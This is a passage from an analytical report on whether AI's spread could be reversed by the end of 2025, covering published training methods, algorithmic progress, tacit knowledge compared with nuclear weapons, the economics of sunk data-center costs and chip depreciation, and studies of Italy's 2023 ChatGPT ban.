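DeepSeek did not need to learn OpenAI's secret method, because its own researchers had published the group-scoring procedure in early 2024, months before o1 appeared. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how closely the two methods match. This makes containment harder, because keeping one company's method secret does not stop another from developing the same ability independently. OpenAI also could not hide that its method worked, which probably helped rivals decide where to spend their effort, though DeepSeek might have developed the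 ability anyway.

Cheap imitations followed within days. The Independent's *DeepSeek AI replicated for just $30 using Countdown game* reports that a group at the University of California, Berkeley, claimed to have reproduced R1 for under $30. DeepSeek had said that its model cost less than $6 million. The group's model, TinyZero, learned to play a puzzle in which the player combines random numbers to reach a target. The puzzle suits the method because a program can check answers instantly.

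The headline overstates the result. Jiayi Pan, who led the work, wrote that "we reproduced DeepSeek R1-Zero in the CountDown game", which refers only to a training method applied to a single puzzle. Thirty dollars could not have paid for training a useful language model from scratch, so the group must have started with one that somebody else had trained. TinyZero is good evidence that outsiders could make the published method work at a small scale, but it doesn't show that they could build R1 for $30.

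Still, anyone else can start from an existing model. Guo and colleagues conclude that a model already has the potential to reason after its ordinary training, and that bringing it out takes hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing. By the end of 2025, the weights of many suitable starting models could no longer be recalled, so a group that wanted a reasoning model could skip the most expensive step. To prevent this, a government would have had to remove both the starting models and the knowledge of how to train them to reason.

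### The falling price of a given ability

Published methods also become more useful over time because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computing, which is called algorithmic progress. The direct way to measure it is to find the first model that reached some level of ability and then look for later models that matched it with less computing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses this method to check its other estimates.

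Researchers disagree widely about how fast the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls. The standard estimate, which Ho and colleagues made in 2024 from models of 2012 to 2023, is that it falls to a third each year, and Scher and colleagues use the same figure. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of ability, it fits a line through the models that set a new record for low training compute. The median of these lines gives a 16-fold fall each year, and an average weighted toward the levels it treats as most reliable gives about 60-fold.

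The difference is smaller after one year than after three. At the computing speed that Scher and colleagues assume, sixteen H100 chips would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, and so about eight years to perform the 4 × 10²⁴ used to train R1. The table shows how long the same chips would take to train a model as capable as R1 after three years of progress at each rate.

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Fall after three years | Time on sixteen H100s |
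|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 27-fold | about 15 weeks |
| 16-fold | 4,096-fold | about 17 hours |
| 60-fold | 216,000-fold | about 20 minutes |

Cheaper chips would add to this. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computing per dollar improves about 1.3-fold a year. At that rate, the 27-fold saving in the first row would become a cost saving of about 59-fold.

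The last row is hard to believe. The MIRI estimate covers only about two years of data, and its author doesn't extend it three more years. For the coming year he expects something like a 20-fold fall, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200. His method probably also exaggerates the fall. Developers increasingly tune their models to well-known tests, and test questions end up in training data, so a newer model can match an older one's score without being as capable. Some of the models trained with less computing had also probably learned from the outputs of models trained with more, and their totals don't include the computing used to train those larger models.

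This last objection matters to anyone measuring scientific progress, but it is little reassurance to a government that wants to keep R1's abilities scarce. Other groups can still gain those abilities by copying the teacher models, which are also public.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that many of the gains researchers attribute to better algorithms may result from larger training runs, because some improvements save much more compute at a large scale than at a small one. If so, a small group would gain less from the published methods than one would expect from the averages, and a limit on the size of training runs would also slow progress.

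But small groups can still develop new methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates how much computing went into developing each. It estimates that researchers could still have developed half of them if nobody had been allowed more computing than it took to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, or more than eight H100s at a time. Barnett concludes that such caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

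A later paper, *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), sorts fifteen developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI by how easily they could be reversed. It rates continued algorithmic progress "almost impossible" to reverse. If that progress went on long enough, Barnett writes, training a dangerous model might require only a single consumer graphics card, and controls on computing would no longer work. The rating applies to progress that researchers have already made. At the end of 2025, training costs could not return to their 2020 level, but their level in 2030 still depended on research that nobody had done.

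### How a weapon might be forgotten

The most serious argument that people can lose a technology they have written down concerns nuclear weapons. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) bases this argument on the difference between explicit knowledge, which can be put into words, equations or diagrams, and tacit knowledge, which exists only in people. Knowing how to ride a bicycle is tacit, since most cyclists could not write instructions that would let a stranger do it. Explicit knowledge survives if enough libraries hold it, but tacit knowledge fades when people stop practising and is lost when they die if they have taught nobody.

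If designing a bomb depends on tacit knowledge, a long enough break from the work would partly uninvent the bomb. In *Knowing Machines*, which contains a version of the same study, MacKenzie suggests that two generations would be long enough. Engineers could still build bombs after that, but they would have to work out much of the process again, even with the old drawings.

The early history of the Los Alamos laboratory supports this. By 1943 its physicists had the basic idea of the bomb and most of the relevant theory. Robert Oppenheimer had guessed that three experienced theorists and about as many younger ones could solve the design problems, and the first plan for the laboratory provided for 43 people. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000. They had to learn how to cast explosives without cracks or bubbles, mould plutonium, and set off a shell of explosive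 everywhere at once, none of which was covered in physics textbooks.

Copying the atomic bomb was no faster than developing it. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American design in June 1945. Mackenzie and Spinardi point out in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe and had Stalin's full support, yet they took four years to build a bomb, slightly longer than the Americans had taken. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several of its scientists had worked on the bomb at Los Alamos.

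Iraq is a better comparison for AI because it could buy much of its equipment. It had money, computers, a thorough collection of published research and Western machine tools, but after about fifteen years of effort it still had no bomb in 1991. MacKenzie reports the view that Iraq's greatest weakness was a shortage of skilled people. That shortage was not the only obstacle, since Israel had bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981 and pushed the programme onto a harder route.

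Almost every country that built a bomb also had to make its own plutonium or enriched uranium, so nobody can tell how long the design alone would have taken. MacKenzie admits this and gives three more reasons for caution. Later builders know that the task is possible, and that alone saves them from dead ends. They can learn related skills in nuclear power stations and in companies that work with explosives. And a crude bomb might need much less skill than the weapons that governments wanted.

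### Fogbank

The United States accidentally ran a small version of this experiment with Fogbank, a secret material in some of its nuclear warheads. The government stopped making Fogbank in the early 1990s and dismantled the plant. In 2000 it decided to resume production to refurbish the W76 warhead, according to The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*. It did not succeed until the spring of 2008.

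Government agencies disagreed about why. The GAO, the government's audit office, found that the agency in charge of warheads had lost the knowledge of how to make Fogbank because it had kept few records and nearly all the experts had left. The warhead agency denied this. In answers reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it blamed the ordinary difficulty of opening a new plant, but conceded that retirements "further complicated the task". Los Alamos, however, called its own article on the episode "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained". The solution depended on an impurity, according to Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile*. If the original workers never realised that the impurity mattered, better records would not have helped.

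Fogbank supports both halves of the argument. After a break of less than ten years, a known product had become hard to make. But the loss was temporary. Recovery took about eight years and government funding, and the agency described the new material as at least as good as the old. The agency also knew throughout that Fogbank could be made.

People who fear such a loss also act to prevent it. The Los Angeles Times (1995) described an archive that American weapons scientists were compiling because they thought that within 10 or 20 years the country might otherwise be unable to maintain its bombs or build new ones. A technology would be uninvented only if everyone with the skill stopped practising it and nobody made careful notes.

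### What AI developers know but have not written down

AI research has its own tacit knowledge, some of which appears in DeepSeek's paper. Guo and colleagues report that the setting that limits how far a single training step can change the model makes training unstable if it is too high and discards useful information if it is too low. In the last stage, they made the model's choice of words less random because it had begun to write incoherently. Researchers learned each of these things from training runs that went wrong, and a team without that experience would lose time over the same mistakes. There are surely others that DeepSeek did not think worth mentioning.

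The important difference from the bomb is that AI skills are much cheaper to practice. A weapons designer could fully check a design only by exploding it, and designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that a prediction within 25 percent of the measured force was pretty good. A student who wants a feel for reinforcement learning can run an experiment for thirty dollars and another the next day. Much of the skill is also built into software that anyone can download, so a newcomer does not need manual skills like casting explosives. People could recover lost know-how for experiments of this size in months.

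The largest training runs are more like the work at Los Alamos, because they depend on experience that few people have. Barnett notes that a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips, and nobody can practise at home on faults that appear only when that many run together. If every company stopped these runs for twenty years, the people who had managed them would retire, and their successors would probably waste a lot of money relearning the work. Advanced chip manufacturing seems even easier to lose, since Barnett describes it as among the most complex industrial processes ever developed and notes that new ones have historically taken decades to mature.

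That is some evidence that a long halt could make very large models harder to build again. It applies much less to models like R1, because training costs fall each year, and models that once needed a giant cluster come within reach of the many people who can manage a small one. Even the MIRI draft treaty would let people train small models and keep running existing ones, so they would be unlikely to forget how to do either.

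TinyZero tested only the cheapest part of reproducing R1. A fair test would be to give the published papers and the chips to a capable team that had never worked with a leading developer, and see how long it took to match R1 from scratch. If the team failed repeatedly for reasons an experienced engineer could explain in an afternoon, tacit knowledge would be a real barrier.

### Two attempts to suppress what people already knew

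In 1979 an American magazine, *The Progressive*, planned to print an article with Howard Morland's inferences about the design of the hydrogen bomb. The Department of Energy went to court to stop it and eventually lost. According to MacKenzie, the case drew attention to the article and in effect confirmed some of Morland's guesses. Collecting facts about the bomb became a cause for civil libertarians. A student working for the American Civil Liberties Union found a detailed 1956 report, which officials had declassified by mistake, on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. By the late 1980s the design appeared in an illustrated coffee-table book.

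The American controls on encryption in the 1990s, which Kapoor and Narayanan cite, also failed, with larger consequences. Protesters printed source code on T-shirts, and anybody with a computer could type it in and use it, so publishing the code gave the public the technology itself. Morland's readers had an explanation of the bomb but still had no plutonium to build one.

Anyone who wants to use a published AI method, such as the one in DeepSeek's paper, needs chips. These are easier to get than plutonium but harder to get than a home computer, and each improvement in the algorithms reduces the number needed. At the end of 2025, competent people with no connection to DeepSeek could rebuild a model like R1, but only if they had access to a lot of scarce hardware or started from someone else's weights.

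Suppressing the published methods would be harder than recalling R1. The paper is small enough to email, and thousands of researchers could reconstruct the scoring rule from memory, which nobody could do with hundreds of gigabytes of weights. Scher and colleagues' figure of about 70,000 people at the main AI conferences gives an idea of how many would have to keep quiet, and they live under governments that do not trust one another. By 31 December 2025, the spread of the published methods was effectively irreversible.

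### Publishing less

If the discoverers of an idea never publish it, nobody has to suppress it. The leading companies had already become much more secretive by 2025, mostly for commercial reasons. OpenAI's handling of o1 shows that withholding a method is simple but may delay others only briefly.

A government could go further and restrict the research. Barnett thinks some such limits would be necessary to restrain AI for more than a few months, and suggests, as the MIRI draft treaty does, that officials track and interview researchers. Researchers could move to a country that refuses to cooperate, and a state that won't let inspectors into its military data centers may not let them into a secret research programme either. But fairly few people can push the most advanced work forward, so others might notice if they disappeared into such a programme. Barnett rates a failure of these restrictions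 as difficult to reverse, a grade below the "almost impossible" he gives algorithmic progress. He also warns that restrictions on human researchers would work far less well if AI systems learned to do the research.

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether a method is safe. A company could reduce this problem by showing its work to a regulator but not to the public. Barnett proposes that governments require developers to report what their models can do, which would not oblige them to publish their methods.

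Barnett observes that in 2026 large companies and smaller groups were still publishing ways to spread a training run over many separate sites, although such methods could let people train large models on small clusters that nobody monitors. At the end of 2025, these companies and groups could still have withheld any methods they had not yet published.

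## Whether money sunk in data centers forces their continued use

Unlike published weights and methods, which last without upkeep, a data center stops running when its owner, who is easy to find, stops paying for electricity. Companies could therefore have switched off the data centers they had built by the end of 2025. The dispute is whether they had spent so much that they could not afford to stop.

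### The scale of the spending

The American companies Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent, were among the largest spenders. In autumn 2025 their forecasts of capital spending for the year totaled $380 billion, according to *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2025) in the Greek business newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος. Microsoft's forecast, however, was for a financial year ending in June 2026. Mint later put the total for 2025 at over $400 billion, which includes some spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's spending on warehouses.

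Engineers usually measure a data center by the electrical power it can draw. A one-gigawatt data center costs about $50 billion, most of it for chips, according to Roytburg (2025), in *The ‘Big Short’ investor betting $1 billion against the AI bubble*. Amazon told shareholders in a 2026 letter that its cloud business, AWS, had added 3.9 gigawatts in 2025. At full power all year, that added capacity would use about 34 terawatt-hours, roughly as much as three million American homes. The consultancy McKinsey estimated worldwide demand from data centers of all kinds at about 60 gigawatts in 2023. It expected 171 to 219 gigawatts by 2030, with AI taking about 70 percent of capacity, according to Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*.

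The largest companies had traditionally paid for their own data centers, and in 2025 they largely still could. Amazon reported that its free cash flow, the money left after running the business and buying equipment, fell from $38.2 billion in 2024 to $11.2 billion in 2025, mainly because of AI. But outside investors were becoming more important. In October, Meta and funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl agreed to develop Hyperion, a $27 billion campus in Louisiana. Fortune (2025) reported that the asset manager BlackRock bought more than $3 billion of the bonds that financed it.

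Spending and borrowing rose in 2026. The four companies spent $207 billion in the third quarter, up from $113 billion a year earlier, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, summarising the Financial Times. Only Microsoft still had positive free cash flow. The four companies and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds over the first nine months, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*.

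### Why an owner keeps a disappointing site open

Money already spent on a data center should not affect a rational owner's decision to close it or keep it open, because neither choice recovers the money. But the owner now has a finished data center, and running it costs much less than building another.

Suppose a data center costs $9 billion to build. The chips cost $5 billion and last five years, while the building and its power equipment cost $4 billion and last thirty. At 6 percent interest, the owner needs about $1.2 billion a year to recover the cost of the chips and $0.3 billion to recover the rest. Electricity, staff and repairs cost another $1 billion a year. The owner would build it only if they expected revenue of at least $2.5 billion a year.

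If revenue turns out to be $1.5 billion a year, the investment was a mistake, but the owner should still keep the site open because running it costs only $1 billion a year. Closing makes sense only if revenue falls below that amount.

The gap between those two thresholds is a form of hysteresis. If a boom briefly lifts revenue to $3 billion, a site built during it can stay open after revenue falls to $1.5 billion, even though nobody would have built it at that level. This can happen to a single owner with no competitors, so it does not depend on the increasing returns that can lock people into a technology.

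Uncertainty widens the gap between the price at which a firm should enter a market and the price at which it should leave. Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, analysed a firm whose price moves unpredictably. He found that it should enter only when the price exceeds its full cost and, once in, should tolerate some losses before leaving. The gap was significant even when the sunk costs were small.

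Keeping the data center open at a loss can make financial sense. Suppose this year's revenue is only $900 million, so the site loses $100 million. Next year, the last in which its chips will be useful, revenue is equally likely to be $1.5 billion or $500 million. An owner who stays open loses $100 million this year, then makes $500 million next year if revenue is high and closes the site if it is low. The average result is a gain of $150 million.

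An owner who closes now avoids this year's loss but must pay to reopen. If rehiring staff and restarting the equipment cost $400 million, the good case yields only $100 million, and the average gain from closing is $50 million. Staying open is therefore better, though closing would be better if reopening cost less than $200 million. The value of waiting is a reason to keep the machines running here, just as it was a reason to leave the trees standing in the forest example.

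Dixit observes in *Investment and Hysteresis* (1992) that firms stay in business for long periods while making operating losses. *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis* (1989) shows that the gap between the conditions that lead firms to enter a market and those that lead them to leave tends to widen as sunk costs rise. This suggests that data center spending in 2025 made owners less likely to close their sites after a fall in demand.

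However, closing a site costs much less than building it. With revenue of $1.5 billion and three years of useful life left in the chips, the owner would give up $1.5 billion by closing, a sixth of what it spent. A government could offer that much in compensation. Customers would also lose a service that may be worth more to them than they pay for it, but that loss depends on how much they need AI, not on what the site cost to build.

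Data centers stayed open more because of demand than because of sunk costs. Amazon told its shareholders that it was selling new capacity as fast as it could install it. If sites earn enough to justify building more, their owners want to keep running them regardless of what they have already spent. Sunk costs would matter only if revenue covered the cost of running a site but not the cost of building it as well, and then only for as long as the equipment lasted.

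### Chips, buildings and power

Amazon expects its data center buildings to last more than 30 years, but its chips, servers and networking equipment only five or six. A site's owner therefore has to decide several times over the building's life whether to pay for new chips. The table applies the earlier example, in which a set of chips costs $5 billion, to chips with different useful lives. Each figure is the yearly revenue needed to justify the decision.

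| Useful life of chips | Build a new site | Refit an existing site with new chips | Keep running the old chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $4.0 billion | $3.7 billion | $1.0 billion |
| 3 years | $3.2 billion | $2.9 billion | $1.0 billion |
| 5 years | $2.5 billion | $2.2 billion | $1.0 billion |
| 6 years | $2.3 billion | $2.0 billion | $1.0 billion |

In every row of the table, an owner with revenue of $1.5 billion will run the old chips until they are no longer useful and then not replace them. Past spending therefore keeps the site open for at most six years. A shorter chip life widens the gap between the revenue that justifies building and the revenue below which the owner would close, because the owner has less time to recover the cost. It also means the owner must decide sooner whether to replace the chips. The building lasts for decades, but it lowers the revenue needed to carry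 on by only $0.3 billion a year.

Data centers contain chips of different ages, so a site that nobody refits would lose capacity over several years rather than all at once. Owners may also replace chips that still work. If a site can't get more electricity, each old chip uses power that could run a newer, faster one.

The power supply lasts longer than the chips and has more uses. The grid operator told Nscale, a British company building a data center at Loughton in Essex, not to expect electricity until the 2030s, according to Hindustan Times' *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale data center deal in UK*. Where the wait is that long, a factory might want a data center's large grid connection even if demand for AI collapsed. The gas plant that the energy company Entergy is building beside Hyperion, which Bisnow describes, could also supply other customers. These other uses make it easier for the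 owners to recover some of their money, but they also mean the plant could keep burning gas after the data center closed.

### The dispute over how long chips last

Companies spread the cost of a chip over the years they expect to use it, a practice called depreciation. If a company buys $60 billion of chips and expects them to last three years, it reports a cost of $20 billion a year. If it expects them to last six years, it reports $10 billion a year, and its profits look $10 billion higher in each of the first three years, even though it has paid the same amount of cash.

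In January 2025 Meta raised the expected life of some servers and network equipment to 5.5 years, from four to five. Amazon cut the expected life of some of its equipment that month from six years to five, a year after raising it from five, according to its annual report for 2024. It also retired some servers early, at a cost of about $920 million in the last quarter of 2024. Amazon attributed both decisions to faster technical progress, particularly in AI.

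Michael Burry, an investor known for predicting the 2008 housing crash, accused large technology companies in November 2025 of stretching these estimates to make their profits look better. He calculated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Roytburg notes that Meta's change is in the direction Burry described but does not prove his total. The Economist estimated that depreciating the equipment of five large companies over three years would cut their annual pre-tax profits by $26 billion, or about 8 percent.

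The critics disagree about how long a chip remains economically useful. Richard Jarc, an analyst at Uncovered Alpha, thinks it is one or two years, partly because Nvidia now releases a new generation every year. Jim Morrow, who heads the investment firm Callodine Capital, says that chips worth $35 billion lose a billion dollars each month they sit without power, which implies a life of about three years. If the chips lasted 5.5 years, as Meta assumes, the monthly loss would be about $530 million. Morrow told Roytburg that he owned no technology shares, so he had less to lose if investors accepted his argument.

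Nvidia replied that customers still fully use A100 chips shipped six years earlier, according to a summary by the financial website AllMind AI. This suggests that chips stay useful for more than one or two years, but heavy use doesn't by itself show that the work is profitable. Jarc argues that demand for older chips stays high because a few companies sell computing to their users below cost. If those companies ran out of money, some of that demand would disappear.

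An owner should keep a chip running for as long as it earns more than it costs to run, whatever lifespan the accounts assume. If Jarc is right, most of the chips bought in 2025 will be worth little by 2027, but if the A100s are typical, they could stay in use until 2031 or later. The shorter life that critics predict would be bad for shareholders, but it would also mean that past spending on chips keeps data centers open for less time.

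### How Microsoft and Meta kept a way out

Microsoft showed in early 2025 that a company could retreat from some of its plans. Fortune (2025) reported in February that Microsoft had cancelled leases for "a couple of hundred megawatts" in the United States, according to analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen. That was about 1 percent of Microsoft's leased power, which Data Center Frontier's *Does It Matter If Microsoft Is Cancelling AI Data Center Leases?* estimates at roughly 20 gigawatts. In March the analysts raised their figure to 2 gigawatts in the United States and Europe, but DCD, a data center news site, notes that this included deferrals as well as cancellations.

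Fidelity's *Microsoft pulls back from more data center leases in US and Europe* reports TD Cowen's finding that Google took over some of the capacity abroad and Meta took over some in the United States. Microsoft also kept to its plan to spend $80 billion that year. Its retreat is good evidence that one company can give up a site, but it probably did little to reduce the total amount of computing, since that would require its rivals to hold back too.

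Microsoft continued to withdraw from individual deals. It left the Loughton project in 2026, and in November The Insider, citing the Financial Times, reported that Microsoft had declined an option to rent much more capacity from Nscale in Texas. That deal would have been worth tens of billions of dollars. Because Microsoft had bought only an option, it could refuse without breaking a lease, and Nscale had to look for other customers.

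Meta has a similar choice at Hyperion. Blue Owl's funds own 80 percent of the project and Meta owns the rest (Meta, 2025). Meta will rent the whole campus once it is built, under initial four-year leases that it can extend. Comparable leases usually last at least ten years, according to Bisnow. The $27 billion covers the buildings and their long-lived power, cooling and network equipment.

In return for the short leases, Meta promised to make a payment if it leaves during the first 16 years of operation and certain conditions are met. The payment depends on what the campus is worth at that time, and it is capped. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Meta guarantees a value of $20 billion and its payment is capped at $6 billion. If the campus is worth $17 billion when Meta leaves, Meta pays the $3 billion difference. If the campus is worth $12 billion, Meta pays $6 billion and the other investors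 lose the remaining $2 billion.

A guarantee of this kind costs the most when demand for data centers is low, which is also when Meta would most want to leave. But Meta knows the most it would have to pay, so leaving would be expensive but possible. The campus would remain, and its owners would have good reason to find another tenant, even at a much lower rent.

### Cancelled projects and state moratoriums

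Local opponents stopped many more projects in 2026. Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) cites a count by Heatmap, an energy news service, which found that companies cancelled at least $260 billion in planned investment after sustained local opposition. About half of the cancellations came from July through September. The true total may be higher, because only about 60 percent of projects disclose their planned investment. Companies cancelled about half of the projects that met local opposition during the year.

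State governments also intervened, and by October moratoriums in Texas and New York had stalled more projects, which Heatmap did not fully include in its count. The Insider reported that newly elected Democratic governors, including the one in Texas, called for an immediate moratorium after the November elections. A state can therefore slow construction without other states' agreement, though a developer may build elsewhere.

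Amazon gave up one data center project after buying the land. It paid $427 million for a former university campus in Loudoun County, Virginia, where it planned four data center buildings. After residents objected, it agreed never to build data centers on the site, and to give the county 25 acres and $5 million for housing. Freedom Bunker's *Data Center Alley Goes Dark* (2026), which draws on the Washington Post, says that most of the land will go to housing and other uses. The purchase price was about 0.2 percent of the $200 billion that Amazon had planned to spend that year, so the company could afford to abandon the project.

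These cases mostly show that people could prevent new data centers, not that they could close existing ones. None of them involved an owner closing a large, profitable AI data center filled with working chips. Such a closure would be a much better test, because the owner would have to give up income and not only a planned project.

### What happened to the fibre

Infrastructure can stay in use after the companies that built it go bankrupt, as happened after the telecom boom of the late 1990s. Telecom companies had laid far more fibre-optic cable than their customers then needed. Global Crossing and WorldCom, two of the largest, filed for bankruptcy in 2002, but the cable stayed in the ground. New owners bought networks for much less than they had cost to build, and internet traffic later grew to use more of the cable.

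The same could happen to the site in the earlier example. With revenue of $1.5 billion, it earns $0.5 billion a year more than its running costs, but its builder needs three times that to recover the investment. If the builder borrowed heavily, it may go bankrupt. A buyer who pays $1 billion for the site and runs it for three more years will collect $1.5 billion after running costs, a profit of $0.5 billion before interest. The data center therefore keeps running under a new owner.

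A fall in the share prices of AI companies may not reverse the spread of the technology. A crash could even increase the use of AI for a while, because the new owners of the data centers could afford to sell computing more cheaply.

However, the comparison with fibre-optic cable somewhat fits data center buildings and grid connections, but not chips. Cable lasts for decades, costs little to leave unused, and can carry more data if engineers change the equipment at each end. Chips age quickly and use a great deal of electricity. A buyer in 2028 could get several years of cheap computing from chips that a bankrupt company had bought in 2026, but after that somebody would have to pay full price for new ones.

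### Political pressure to keep them running

When a data center closes, the local government loses money as well as the owner. Loudoun County had about 233 data center buildings in 2026, which brought in about $1.2 billion in property tax, or 39 percent of the county's budget. A county that depends this much on data centers looks a little like the rentier states that Kulveit and colleagues describe. It would have to raise other taxes or cut services if the companies left.

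Many savers also have money at stake. Morrow estimates that nearly half the money in 401(k) accounts, the main type of workplace pension in the United States, depends on six large companies. He thinks the boom will end in a bailout, as he says earlier booms did. In October 2026, President Trump urged developers to share money with local communities and told them to "MAKE DEALS, and get them built!"

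But there was also pressure against data centers. In an August 2026 poll, 75 percent of Americans said they would oppose one near their homes, while opinion had been about evenly split a year earlier. Loudoun's leaders also kept Amazon's new buildings off the campus, despite the taxes the buildings would have brought. The county did not close any existing sites, which would have been a harder choice.

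Data centers also provide few permanent jobs for their cost. Meta employed thousands of construction workers at Hyperion but expects the finished campus to support just over 500 operational jobs. The $27 billion works out to more than $50 million per operational job. Once construction ends, a politician's decision to close such a site would anger fewer workers than closing a car factory of similar value. The investors, the utility and the county treasurer would probably object more strongly than the workers.

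Such pressure can make governments unwilling to close data centers, but they would still be able to. A few companies own or rent most of the largest sites, and governments know where the sites are. If a government closed all of them while demand was high, compensation could run to hundreds of billions of dollars. This is a known kind of loss, and it would fall as the chips aged. The data centers built by the end of 2025 were therefore expensive to close, but the money sunk in them did not make them effectively irreversible.

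### What closing would leave behind

Some effects would remain even if every data center shut down. Schön and colleagues report that Google's greenhouse gas emissions were 51 percent higher in 2024 than in 2019, despite more efficient equipment and more renewable energy. Microsoft's had risen 29 percent since 2020, largely because of AI infrastructure. These figures cover each company's total emissions, so they don't measure the effect of AI alone.

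Part of the carbon dioxide that people release stays in the air for centuries. Machines can remove some of it, but at the end of 2025 they removed only small amounts, at high cost. Closing a data center prevents its future emissions, unless someone moves the work to another site or keeps its gas plant running for other customers. It does not undo the emissions from making its chips, pouring its concrete and generating the electricity it has already used. Those emissions were effectively irreversible on the timescale of government and company plans.

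## Whether people and organisations can go back to working without AI

Data centers stay open mainly because customers want what they produce, so it matters whether customers could do without it. At the end of 2025 an office could cancel its AI subscriptions in minutes, but what it would have lost is harder to say. Most of the useful evidence comes from cases where a government, a company or a group of researchers took AI away from people who were using it.

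### How many people used AI, and how much

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October 2025 that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. Surveys of workers and businesses gave very different pictures of AI use at work. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) cites a 2024 Microsoft survey in which three-quarters of knowledge workers, people who work mainly with information, already used AI at work. In the US Census Bureau's regular survey of businesses, however, just under 10 percent of firms in August 2025 reported recently using AI to produce goods or services. These figures could both be right, because an employee who asks ChatGPT to tidy up an email is using AI at work, but her employer may not think of that as producing anything with AI. The Census figure also counts every firm equally, regardless of size.

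None of these figures measures dependence. Weekly users include both people who ask a chatbot for one recipe a week and programmers who work with it all day. To measure their dependence, we need to know how much work they would lose if the tool disappeared, and for how long.

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked surveys of chatbot use in Denmark to official data on pay and working hours. Most employers in the occupations that AI affects most had introduced chatbots in some organised way, and workers said the tools made them more productive. Yet two years after ChatGPT's launch, neither earnings nor recorded hours had measurably changed, and the data ruled out effects larger than 2 percent. If employers had handed a large part of the work to AI and let staff go, hours would have fallen. So at the end of 2024, the people needed to do the work without AI were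 mostly still on the payroll.

Giving up chatbots would probably also have left employers with only a small, manageable amount of extra work. Danish users had earlier reported saving an average of 2.8 percent of their working hours, or about one hour in a 37-hour week.

The way people spent their time at work had changed. Humlum and Vestergaard found that employers had reorganised jobs and added new tasks, such as producing content with AI. Reorganising work around a technology makes it harder to give up, as happened when factories rearranged their machines around electric motors. But an employer can reassign tasks again as long as it still has the staff.

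### Four weeks without ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns. OpenAI blocked users in Italy and restored their access on 28 April, after answering the authority's objections. Researchers rarely get such a useful experiment, because everyone in Italy lost the tool on the same day, whether or not they wanted to stop using it, while people in neighbouring countries kept it. If output fell by 10 percent in Italy and by 4 percent in France over the same weeks, the ban would probably explain about 6 points of the Italian fall.

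*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared more than 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France, and reported that Italian developers' output halved for two working days after Italy banned ChatGPT, then recovered. The paper measured output by releases, which are finished versions of a program that other people can install. Releases fell only among developers who listed an employer or another organisation on their profile. On an ordinary day about 2.4 percent of these developers published a release, and the ban cut that by 1.2 percentage points. Broader counts of the same developers' activity showed no clear change.

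Their later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), replaced this finding. It used data on more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison, and looked at the four working days before Easter week and the first four working days of the ban. Overall, losing ChatGPT had no significant effect on the quantity or quality of Italians' work. Experienced developers closed fewer issues (reports of bugs or requests for improvements), though the evidence for this was fairly weak. Less experienced developers, those who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, did better without ChatGPT. They were about 10 percent more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days of the ban, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes.

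Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that beginners had been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes. They cite a test in which it got 52 percent of 517 programming questions wrong, and users overlooked the errors 39 percent of the time. They also say ChatGPT may simply have been a distraction.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, studied the same ban over a longer period and came to nearly the opposite view of beginners. They followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week ban to four weeks after it, counting new projects, changes to code and proposed changes to other people's code. During the ban, Italian developers did 6.4 percent less of this than they otherwise would have. The average Italian user recorded about six such actions a week, so the loss was roughly two actions every five weeks. Output was 7.9 percent lower in the first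 week and 7.4 percent lower in the fourth, with no clear effect in the two weeks between, so the loss did not grow steadily.

After the ban, output returned to its earlier level. The newest quarter of users had seen the largest drop in output, 15.2 percent, while more experienced users showed no significant change. Bonabi and colleagues write that the newcomers had not fully recovered four weeks later, and take this as a sign of lasting disruption. But they also report that no group's output after the ban differed significantly from its level before, so the shortfall may be due to chance.

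Kreitmeir and Raschky measured whether a developer did anything productive on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues measured how much productive work the developer did. The papers also defined "less experienced" differently, as the newer half of accounts in one and the newest quarter in the other. The length of the studies explains less than one might expect, because Bonabi and colleagues got similar results when they looked only at the first week of the ban. The average effect seems to have been small, and it is not yet clear whether beginners gained or lost.

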